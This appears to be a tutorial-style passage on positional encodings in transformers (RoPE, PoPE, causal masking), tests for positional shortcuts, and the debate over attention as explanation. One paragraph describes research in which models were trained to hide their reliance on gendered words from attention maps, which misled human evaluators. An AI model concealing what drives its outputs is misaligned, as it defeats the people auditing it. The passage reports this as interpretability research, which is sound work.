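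How much they change depends on the frequency. In the standard version, frequencies range from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. If the query and key arrows in a single pair have length 1 and the same starting angle, a perfect match, the pair's score is cos(distance × frequency).

| Distance in tokens | 1 radian per token | 0.001 radians per token | 0.0001 radians per token |
|---|---|---|---|
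| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.99 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | −0.95 | −0.84 | 0.54 |

At the fast frequency, a perfect match three tokens away scores like a complete mismatch. At a frequency of 0.001, the match keeps nearly all of its score over short distances and about half of it at 1,000 tokens. Slow pairs suit content matching because their score depends mostly on the arrows' starting angles.

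Fast pairs suit positional attention. If the key's arrow starts one radian ahead of the query's and the frequency is 1, the score is 1 for the previous token, but only 0.54 for the current token and the one two places back. In Phi-1, a small language model, the heads that used the fastest pair most strongly had an offset of about one radian, according to *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025). A single fast pair isn't enough, because its score repeats about every six tokens and is back up to 0.96 at a distance of seven. In one head that Jonasson examined, a slow pair lowered the score at long distances, where the faster pairs would otherwise have peaked again.

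Barbero and colleagues found a similar division in Gemma 7B. Heads that relied on the fastest pairs attended to a fixed relative position, but on average the queries and keys were longest in the slow pairs. They suspect the slow pairs carry content. The lengths are indirect evidence for this, because they only limit how much a pair can affect the score. They also found a head that used both kinds of information, attending to an apostrophe only if it was the previous token.

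The common claim that RoPE makes attention fade with distance holds if the query and key vectors start out aligned, but they don't have to be. Barbero and colleagues proved that for any query and any distance, there is a key whose score is highest at exactly that distance. *LLM Biases* (2026) also concludes that RoPE can produce a positional bias without favouring either early or recent tokens.

### Content matching over long distances

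If a relevant word can be anywhere in a long text, a fast-rotating pair of dimensions may have turned by any angle, so it can't contribute reliably to the match. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, tested whether models leave these dimensions unused. They first trained a small attention model to look up values by key in random subsets of stored key-value pairs. With RoPE, the model put little weight on the fastest dimensions, and removing them barely affected the loss. Without RoPE, the dimensions didn't differ in this way.

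They then gave three language models questions with 20 documents each, only one of which contained the answer, and set some of the 128 query dimensions to zero in the attention heads that attended most to these documents. The table gives accuracy averaged over questions with the answer in the 1st, 10th or 20th document.

| Dimensions removed | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
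| None | 54.1% | 56.7% | 58.7% |
| 16 fastest | 55.0% | 56.9% | 61.3% |
| 32 fastest | 53.4% | 56.9% | 56.5% |
| 16 slowest | 27.7% | 46.2% | 19.9% |
| 32 slowest | 15.2% | 36.6% | 0.6% |

Distance also mattered for Llama. Without the 16 slowest dimensions, its accuracy fell from 60% to 14% when the answer was in the first document, but didn't fall when the answer was in the last document, next to the question. Qwen's accuracy collapsed in both cases. The fast dimensions may still be useful in other heads, since Chiang and Yogatama removed them only from heads that attend over long distances.

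Even slow pairs drift over a long enough text. At the standard settings, the slowest pair makes about two full turns over the 128,000 tokens that Llama 3 can process. The developers of Llama 3 slowed it to about 1/500,000 radians per token, at which a perfect match still scores 0.97 over the full length. Barbero and colleagues instead stopped rotating the slowest quarter of the pairs. In a 2-billion-parameter model, this lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 4.463 to 4.441 on one dataset and made almost no difference on another. Removing all positional encoding raised it to 4.859 on the first dataset. According to *LeRoPE* (2026), later work found that switching off the slowest rotations after training also does little harm.

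Khan and colleagues found that rotating about 10% of the dimensions was enough to match the final loss of full RoPE. The other 90% can then compare content regardless of distance. But they didn't test whether the models find a word that has moved, and a low loss on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that they do.

RoPE is the most common choice in current models, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), but developers apply it in different ways. Khan and colleagues list the Llama series and most Qwen models as rotating all dimensions, GLM-4.5 as rotating half, and Qwen3-Next as rotating a quarter. Llama 4 and Cohere's Command A omit RoPE in some layers. These models all have published weights and date from 2025 or earlier, so newer or closed models may differ.

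### Separating content from position

In the RoPE formula, the starting angles depend on the words and determine the distance at which a pair scores highest. Suppose the keys of "goalkeeper" and "striker" differ by 0.5 radians in one pair. Their best distances then differ by 5 tokens at a frequency of 0.1 and by 500 tokens at 0.001.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues removed this interaction in an encoding called PoPE. It turns each of the $d$ numbers in a query or key into a positive length with the softplus function, $\ln(1 + e^x)$, and sets the angle from the position alone:

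$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{c=1}^{d} \mu^q_c\, \mu^k_c \cos\!\big((j-i)\,\theta_c + \delta_c\big).$$

The offset $\delta_c$ is learned but the same for all words, so a word's content can change how strongly each component counts but not the distance at which that component peaks. Content and position are still multiplied together, so a strong match in a fast component raises or lowers the word's score depending on its distance.

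To test the separation, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues designed a task called Indirect Indexing. The model receives a string of 20 to 40 different letters, along with one of those letters and a shift. Given "z, −3", for example, it must output the letter three places to the left of "z". It has to find "z" by content, wherever it is, and then find the answer by position alone. They trained eight-layer transformers on a million examples, with three random starts for each encoding.

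| Encoding | Accuracy on Indirect Indexing |
|---|---|
| PoPE | 94.8% |
| RoPE on half the dimensions | 28.5% |
| ALiBi on half the heads | 27.4% |
| RoPE | 11.2% |
| Learned vectors added to the embeddings | 10.1% |
| Fixed sinusoidal vectors added to the embeddings | 1.9% |

ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. The sinusoidal result matches random guessing among the 52 upper- and lower-case letters. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues deliberately kept the training set fairly small, so the low scores on the task show that models with the other encodings learn it slowly, not that they can never solve it.

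The gains on ordinary language were much smaller. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained models of three sizes on web text and compared their perplexity and their average accuracy on six language tests.

| Parameters | Perplexity, RoPE | Perplexity, PoPE | Average accuracy, RoPE | Average accuracy, PoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 21.55 | 21.33 | 45.33% | 46.19% |
| 253 million | 18.88 | 18.55 | 48.76% | 48.78% |
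| 774 million | 15.85 | 15.45 | 51.80% | 52.46% |

PoPE's lead in perplexity grew from 1.0% to 2.5% across the three model sizes, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the largest model is small by current standards. PoPE also needs more computation. For the 774-million-parameter model, it needs about 6% more per layer at 1,024 tokens and 17% more at 4,096.

The difference was larger on texts longer than those in training. The models were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested them on books in sequences of up to 10,240. RoPE's perplexity rose sharply, especially in larger models, while PoPE's stayed largely stable without further training. YaRN, a method for extending RoPE, worked up to the 4,096 tokens used in its additional training but deteriorated beyond that. Stable perplexity doesn't prove that a model finds distant words, though,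 because nearby words are often enough to predict the next one.

### Adding a preference for positions

Litman and Guo (2026), in *You Need Better Attention Priors*, separate content and position by adding them. They start from a known result about the softmax: its weights are the best compromise between favouring high scores and staying close to equal weights. If a prior distribution $\pi$ over positions replaces the equal weights, the best compromise becomes

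$$\alpha_j \propto \pi_j\, e^{s_j},$$

which is the same as adding $\log \pi_j$ to the score. If the prior for one position doubles, the odds of its token double too, whatever the word.

Their method, GOAT, learns this prior as the sum of two preferences, one for certain distances, built from sines and cosines, and one for certain absolute positions. A few dimensions of each query and key hold the positional part, and the rest compare content without rotation. Litman and Guo argue that RoPE ties the strength of a positional preference to the lengths of the query and key, which also encode content. They report that GOAT outperforms existing methods on long-context retrieval, computer vision and computational biology.

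With an additive prior, moving a word changes its score by the same amount whatever the word is, so the earlier condition on $D$ and $B$ applies directly. But each head applies the same prior to every query. It can't attend three places back for one query and five for another, as Indirect Indexing requires, unless other heads or layers help. An additive prior also doesn't prevent a positional shortcut, since training can raise the prior for whichever position usually holds the discriminative word.

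### What the causal mask adds

A causal mask can favour early tokens even without a positional encoding and with equal scores for all tokens. Suppose each token in a five-token sentence spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the last token's vector draws equally on all five tokens. In the second layer, the last token averages the five vectors from the first layer. The first token has contributed to all five of them, but the last token only to its own.

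| Position of the word | Influence after one layer | After two layers | After two layers with residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

After two layers, "goalkeeper" has an influence of 0.26 at position 2 and 0.09 at position 4. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) proves that the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, provided the weights stay bounded. The scores can't prevent this, because the softmax gives every permitted token a weight above zero.

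Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to find the matching item among eight and give its label, with the match equally likely at every position. They then placed identical items at two positions, so that content could not distinguish them, and varied which of the two had the correct label. Deeper networks were more biased toward the earlier position. RoPE reduced this bias, and a distance penalty like ALiBi's reduced it more.

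In another experiment, the matching item in the training data was always first or last. Networks with RoPE or sinusoidal encodings learned to favour both ends, while those with only a causal mask learned to favour the first position but not the last. The mask therefore doesn't work like a general positional encoding, and the biases a model learns from data depend partly on its architecture.

Large language models don't collapse onto the first token as the theorem predicts, and Wu and colleagues left this discrepancy unexplained. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to *residual connections*, which add each layer's output to the token's existing vector. The last column of the table shows the effect when half of each new vector comes from the old one. The last token keeps much of its own content, so influence is highest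 at the two ends and lowest near the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) also derives a U-shaped profile from the causal mask and residual connections alone.

Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that the collapse depends on attention's total contribution across all layers. If its share stays constant, the first token still dominates in the limit of infinite depth, but real models have a finite number of layers. They compared predicted and measured influence at each position in 30 combinations of models and datasets. When the predictions accounted for residual connections, with a strength estimated for each layer, the average discrepancy fell from 0.62 to 0.09.

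With RoPE, position affects the attention score only through the distance between tokens. But *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) points out that the network still gets information about absolute position from the causal mask, because the softmax sums over more tokens at later positions.

These profiles describe influence averaged over many texts or under equal attention, and a strong content match can largely override them. If "goalkeeper" scores 5 in both layers of the example without residual connections, and the fillers score 0, its influence is 0.99 at position 2 and 0.96 at position 4.

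## Detecting reliance on position by moving the word

Anyone who can run a trained model can test whether it relies on content or position. The test is to move the discriminative word to different positions, change as little else as possible, and compare the accuracy at each position.

### A position-controlled test

Suppose a classifier labels five-word sentences as sport or politics. The words of "The goalkeeper arrived late yesterday" can form four acceptable sentences, each with "goalkeeper" at a different position.

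| Position of "goalkeeper" | Sentence |
|---|---|
| 2 | The goalkeeper arrived late yesterday |
| 3 | Yesterday the goalkeeper arrived late |
| 4 | Late yesterday the goalkeeper arrived |
| 5 | Late yesterday arrived the goalkeeper |

Position 1 isn't available because "the" has to come before "goalkeeper". The test has four steps:

1. Write 200 test sentences of this kind, half about each topic, with a variety of topic words and verbs. Put each sentence into all four orders.
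2. Train the model on other sentences, with the topic word at position 2 in 90% of them and at position 3 in the rest. Keep positions 4 and 5 out of training.
3. Measure accuracy separately at each of the four positions.
4. Run a *conflict test* on sentences with two topic words, one of them in the favoured position. Include each pair in both orders, such as "The senator blamed the goalkeeper" and "The goalkeeper blamed the senator", and count how often the label matches the word at position 2.

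Neither label is correct for the conflict sentences, so the last step measures a preference instead of accuracy. A model that reads only position 2 chooses the label suggested by the word there every time, whereas a model that ignores word order gives both versions of a pair the same label and so agrees with the word at position 2 in exactly half of the sentences. Measuring accuracy as well requires a task that specifies which word determines the label. For example, if the label depends on the job of the person who arrived, "The senator's goalkeeper arrived yesterday" is about sport, and the word at position 2, "senator's", suggests the wrong label.

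The results in this table are invented to illustrate the two kinds of model.

| Test (invented results) | Content-based model | Positional model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at position 2 (90% of training) | 91% | 94% |
| Accuracy at position 3 (10% of training) | 90% | 58% |
| Accuracy at position 4 (held out) | 89% | 51% |
| Accuracy at position 5 (held out) | 90% | 49% |
| Conflict test, label matches position 2 | 52% | 96% |

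With 200 sentences per position, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2 percentage points. The content-based model's small differences are therefore well within the range expected by chance, while the positional model's drop from 94% to 58% is far too large to be explained by chance.

Smaller drops are easier to detect because the same sentences appear at every position. Suppose that, in a set of 200 sentences, a move makes 10 correct answers wrong and 2 wrong answers correct, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. The standard error of this drop is about 1.7 points. With two unrelated sets of 200 sentences, it would be about 3.2 points, and the same drop could easily be due to chance.

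Averaging accuracy over positions can hide a model's reliance on position. On a test set with the same skew as the training data, the two models would score 91% and 90%. If all four positions count equally, the averages are 90% and 63%, but a model that is right 63% of the time at every position would have the same average as the positional one, and only the separate accuracies for each position would distinguish them.

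### What else changes when the word moves

A drop in accuracy may come from the sentence's construction rather than the word's position. "Late yesterday arrived the goalkeeper" is grammatical but old-fashioned, and the model may handle this construction badly. One control is to use the same construction with the topic word back in its usual place, as in "The goalkeeper waited, and late yesterday arrived the bus". If accuracy drops here too, the construction is a likely cause.

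Moving the word also changes its neighbours. "Arrived" follows "goalkeeper" in the first three orders, but "goalkeeper" comes at the end of the last one, so a model that had learned to use the word before "arrived" would fail only at position 5. Moving a whole sentence or passage avoids most of this problem because the word keeps its immediate neighbours.

In sentences of equal length, position 2 is always the same distance from the end. Adding filler words can change a word's position or its distance from the end without changing the other. In "The goalkeeper arrived late yesterday after lunch", "goalkeeper" is still at position 2 but is sixth from the end instead of fourth. In "After lunch the goalkeeper arrived late yesterday", it is at position 4 but still fourth from the end.

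Finally, moving a word can change the correct answer. For example, swapping the adjectives in "not bad but good" reverses the sentiment. People who don't know the test's purpose should therefore label every version, and the tester should discard any sentence whose label changes.

In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) applied similar controls to longer texts. They used 800 questions, each with ten documents, only one of which contained the answer. For each question they wrote ten prompts, moving the relevant document through all ten places and keeping the other nine in the same order. They also tested each question with no relevant document and with only the relevant document. Pythia-2.8B, a small transformer, scored 9% and 64% in these two conditions, so position could only change its score within this range. The smallest transformer they tested scored 0.9% even with only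 the relevant document, so its flat results across positions don't show whether it relies on position.

In a preliminary run with 200 questions, moving the relevant document from the middle to the front raised Pythia's accuracy by 11.5 points. Moving a sham document instead changed accuracy by only 0.5 points, and reordering the irrelevant documents changed it by at most 2.3 points. A different prompt template, however, reduced the front's advantage over the middle from 7.0 points to 0.5. The result of a position test therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so the test should include several prompts. Behera and colleagues describe all these results as exploratory and have not yet used the questions they set aside for confirmation.

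### Moving every token by the same distance

*The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) avoids these confounds by changing only the sentence's position numbers. In a *phase shift* of $k$, the token at position $i$ gets the position vector $p_{i+k}$ instead of $p_i$. With $k = 100$, the words of "The goalkeeper arrived late yesterday" get positions 101 to 105, although no text comes before them. The word order and the distances between words stay the same, so a model that uses only relative positions should give the same output.

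They studied 11 models with learned absolute position vectors, from the RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2 and OPT families. They put a separator token before the sentence and left the special start token at its normal position, because both choices improved the models' results.

The first test used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often each model gave the grammatical one a lower perplexity. All the models except RoBERTa did much worse on shifted sentences. For GPT-2, more than 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity without a shift.

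On six other language tasks, the OPT models usually lost accuracy too, and the larger models were more affected. The losses were smaller when the prompt contained five worked examples. But the effect was erratic, and accuracy on many prompts was highest at a shifted position.

Sinha and colleagues also fine-tuned models at shifts of 0, 100, 200 and 300 and tested each at all four. Models did worse when tested at a different shift from the one used in fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning had tied some of what they learned to particular positions. But models fine-tuned and tested at the same nonzero shift also did worse than unshifted ones, so some of the dependence on position probably came from pretraining.

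A phase shift can't reveal every positional shortcut. "Goalkeeper" remains the second word of the sentence, so a model that always reads the second word could pass. The test also doesn't apply to relative encodings such as RoPE, which most current language models use. Testing those models requires moving words or passages relative to the rest of the text.

### Moving a passage through a long prompt

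*Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) made such tests well known. Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models tended to do best when the document came first or last. GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when the document was in the middle, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

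Li and colleagues repeated the test on newer models with 20 documents and 500 questions per language, placing the relevant document 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. On English questions, the gap between the best and worst position was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models still did somewhat better when the relevant document was at either end, but the effect was far smaller than in GPT-3.5. DeepSeek-V4's gap was larger in Arabic, at 6.2 points.

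With 500 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of up to 2.2 points. The gap between the best and worst results also can never be negative, so gaps of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance. The test was fairly easy too, because the 19 other documents were chosen at random from the same dataset and were usually unrelated to the question.

Position can still matter a lot when a model compares many similar items. *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models selected promising candidates from a long list of steels. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose almost nothing beyond the first 100 entries, while Gemma 4 31B selected from a broader part of the list. The bias was much weaker when the models received small batches.

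The favoured position also varies with the task. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests with the relevant information at the start, middle or end of long pieces of code. Most models did best with information near the end, especially in COBOL, an old programming language. Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy fell to 40% when the information was at the start of 128,000 tokens of COBOL.

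### Retrieval without shared words

Many long-context tests hide one sentence, the "needle", in irrelevant text and ask about it in the same words, so a model can find it by matching words. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the needle is also easier to find because it has nothing to do with the text around it.

The NoLiMa benchmark removes the words that the needle and the question share. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The model has to connect the opera house with Dresden.

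*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares two small models on NoLiMa and on a task called QA-1.

| Model and task | Accuracy at 4K tokens | Accuracy at 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2% | 75.4% |

These scores show an effect of length, not of position. Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa accuracy at 4K tokens rose to 56.5% with a method that adjusts the rotary encoding to suit the question, so the model could have answered some of the questions it originally missed.

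Longer texts also contain more competing material. To separate the effect of length from that of competition, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) held length and needle position fixed and changed only the filler. The needle was a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of questions correctly in texts of up to 32K tokens. With filler made of similar statements about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8K tokens and above.

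Most of this loss came from statements that gave the river a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were 97% to 100% accurate when the other codes all belonged to other things, and 25% to 52% accurate when at least one statement contradicted the needle. When a text gives two codes for the river, nothing in it indicates which is correct, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model failed to find the needle. Every text of 4,096 tokens or more with competing filler contained a contradiction, so the low scores on these texts don't show how well the models ignore codes for other things.

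### Failure to find the word or failure to use it

Even without contradictions, a model can fail because it didn't find the relevant sentence or couldn't use it. In the Dresden example, it may miss the sentence about Yuki, or it may not have learned where the opera house is. Giving the model only the relevant text helps separate these causes. Pythia-2.8B still got 36% of Behera and colleagues' questions wrong under that condition, so a failure to find the text can't explain those errors.

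Another approach is to ask the model for both an answer and the lines that support it. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* by numbering the lines of the text. One text says at line 1,284 that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is who cannot eat brandade, a fish dish. If the model cites line 1,284 but names someone else, it has probably found the evidence and failed to use it. If it answers "Stuart" but cites another line, it may have guessed. In a version of NoLiMa, they place the needle at the start, one third or two thirds of the way through, or at the end, in texts of up to a million characters.

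A model may base its answer on something other than what it cites. Asking for citations may also change the behaviour being measured, since Banerjee and colleagues found that it can help a model reason. Swapping values inside the network is a more direct test.

Li and colleagues looked for the same distinction in DeepSeek-V3.2's errors. They examined 65 questions on which the model did better across the five document positions with its thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers. Without this mode, it failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of them and did not cite the most relevant document in 28%. The remaining 34% had no clear cause. Extra reasoning seems to help with both finding and using information, though the sample is small and includes only questions where it helped.

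*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tried to remove the need for search. In Liu's summary of the experiment, a mask prevented the model from attending to irrelevant tokens, while the relevant tokens kept their original position numbers. Performance still dropped by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens, apparently because the model used the information less well.

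Liu found that masking neutral filler at 32K tokens lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's retrieval accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left unmasked didn't lower it at all. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which models don't encounter in training, so the method may itself cause errors. But unmasked filler sometimes lowered accuracy too. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, about 4,000 tokens of blank space reduced the same model's accuracy from 59% to 36%, while neutral text reduced it only to 57.5%.

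### Answer order in multiple-choice questions

The options in a multiple-choice question can appear in any order, so position can be tested without changing the grammar. Li and colleagues put the correct option at A for every MMLU question, then at B, C and D. The table gives the gap between the best and worst positions in percentage points, with thinking mode off. In the last two columns, the models reasoned step by step before answering.

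| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, 5 examples | Step by step | Step by step, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased, but the results in other languages are less clear. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, and its average over the four other languages was 9.2 points, the same as Qwen3-8B's. With 1,425 questions per language, a 20-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

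This design also can't separate a preference for the first option from a preference for the letter A, because the first option is always labeled A. *GYROval* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the letter matters more. Letting each option keep its letter when it moves separates the two preferences.

Testing all orders of four options takes 24 prompts per question, but four rotations are enough to put every option in every position once. *Maya a1* (2026), which tests a model that chooses between options, uses only rotations when there are few options. It also reports the *flip rate*, how often individual answers change, because average accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change.

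Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, found this in current models. They gave each model 1,700 difficult questions with the options in eight different orders, and each option kept its letter. When they reversed the original order, GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 correct answers and gained 62, so its accuracy hardly changed. It also switched from one wrong answer to another in 52 cases, so 10% of its answers changed in total.

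Some of these answers might have changed without any reordering, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Song and colleagues therefore also ran every question eight times in its original order. For each condition, they counted how many of the initially correct answers became wrong at least once. Jev is a model designed to choose between given options, while the other two in the table are ordinary language models.

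| Model | Correct answers lost, same order | Correct answers lost, different orders |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (two versions) | 8.8–9.2% | 27.0–27.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42.1% | 48.0% |

Jev was the most consistent of the three when the order stayed the same, but reordering affected it most. For all six ordinary language models, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, reordering raised the share of questions with changed answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points over repetition. Without the repeated runs, much of their ordinary variation would have looked like an effect of position.

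Very high accuracy can hide an order effect too. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found that shuffling the options had no meaningful effect on the accuracy of eight reasoning models on a law school admission test. But GPT-5 got only about 12 of the 1,037 questions in the larger test set wrong, an accuracy of 98.8%. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), an earlier study of four models could detect position bias only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A test for positional shortcuts therefore needs questions that the model usually but not always answers correctly.

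## What attention maps and salience scores show

Looking at where a model attends is a quicker check than moving words. An *attention map* is a grid with a row for each token that a layer updates and a column for each token it can attend to. Brighter cells mean larger weights. If a head gives "goalkeeper" a weight of 0.65 and each filler 0.09, the row for the marker token has one bright cell and four dim ones.

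The bright cell means that one head, in one layer, gave a large weight to the vector at the position of "goalkeeper". It doesn't follow that the word determined the answer.

One reason a bright cell in an attention map can contribute little is that its value vector may be short. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08 to the result. A weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 adds a vector of length 0.4, five times as long, though its cell is a quarter as bright.

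After the first layer, the vector at a word's position can also contain information from other words. A bright cell at "arrived" in the second layer may therefore reflect the topic word, "goalkeeper".

Finally, later layers may not use what an attention head copies. A head might copy the tense of "arrived" into the marker's vector, but tense doesn't help classify topics.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

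In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested how well attention weights identify the words behind a prediction. Most of their models had a recurrent network that read the text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, then compared that ranking with rankings by gradient and by *leave-one-out* score. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, and the leave-one-out score measures how much the output changes when the word is removed.

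Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball. It rose to about 0.65 on both when they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately. The recurrent network mixes information between words before attention acts on them, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Irrelevant words can also lower τ, but gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other much better on the same texts.

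In a second test, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's vectors and changed only its attention weights. The model had labelled one review negative with most of its attention on "waste". Different weights that emphasized "was" gave essentially the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For many texts, they found very different weights that gave essentially the same prediction. Such weights were harder to find for medical records that the model had classified as diabetic, where a few words are strong evidence.

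If every position has the same value vector, any set of weights gives the same output, because the weights sum to one. A recurrent network that spreads the evidence over many positions makes the value vectors more similar. The alternative weights therefore prove only that the weight on the position of "waste" wasn't essential, not that the word was unimportant.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced these alternative weights, which Jain and Wallace had searched for separately for each text. They also pointed out that some of the tasks barely needed attention. With all weights fixed at equal values, the F1 score (a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts, compared with a drop from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records.

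Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a second model to match the first one's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. This worked, although its weights couldn't differ from the first model's as much as in the text-by-text search without changing the predictions. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the original ones, they gave them to a simple network that processes each word without its context. The table gives the network's F1 scores with weights from different sources.

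| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Weights from the ordinary model helped on every task, so they contain information about which words matter. This fits the earlier results on how training directs attention to predictive words. The alternative weights did much worse on three of the four tasks. But a weight can be informative about the task without explaining how the original model reached its answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the alternatives should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

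In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention. They checked only whether a large weight marks an important vector at the attention layer, not whether it marks an important word in the original text. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In models whose final attention layer combined sentences, usually ten or fewer, setting the highest weight to zero changed the class in only about 9% to 14% of texts.

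They also removed vectors one by one, starting with the highest attention weight, until the model's predicted class changed. They then repeated this in order of the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model that mixed information between words or sentences before attention, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. The gradient probably does better because it depends on both the value vector and how the classifier uses it. In models without such mixing, attention weights did about as well as gradients or better.

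A model can also rely on a word whose cell in the attention map is dim. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to give very little weight to words that the task depended on, and most of the models kept nearly all of their accuracy. The researchers then showed three people biographies, with words highlighted according to the attention of models that used gender to predict a person's occupation. With ordinary attention, the participants thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the model trained to give gendered words little weight, they thought so for none, although it was just as accurate and still used gender.

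When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention weights on all pronouns to zero in a task that depended on pronouns, one recurrent model still classified over 99% of texts correctly. The recurrent models had moved the pronoun information to neighbouring vectors. A model with attention directly on the word embeddings couldn't do this, but its pronoun embeddings became longer, which offset their small weights. A small weight therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores a word. The results don't show that most attention maps are deceptive, because ordinary training doesn't reward a model for hiding its attention.

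The experiments support using attention weights as rough clues, but not as a ranking of how much each word influenced the answer. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considered the wider dispute unlikely to end soon. Bastings and Filippova suggested avoiding the dispute in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), arguing that anyone who wants to know which input words mattered should use methods designed to measure that. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from recurrent networks with one attention layer. Large language models mix information between tokens in every layer, so it is probably even harder to link a weight in a late layer to a particular word.

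### Weighting attention by vector length

An attention map can take account of short value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed replacing each weight $\alpha_j$ with the length of what the token contributes to the sum,

$$\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_j \lVert f(x_j) \rVert,$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. In the example above, this replaces weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with contributions of 0.08 and 0.4.

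Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives very large weights to a separator token at the end of each paragraph, yet changing these weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi's team found that the separator contributes little because its vectors are short where its weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words. They suggest that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to collect.

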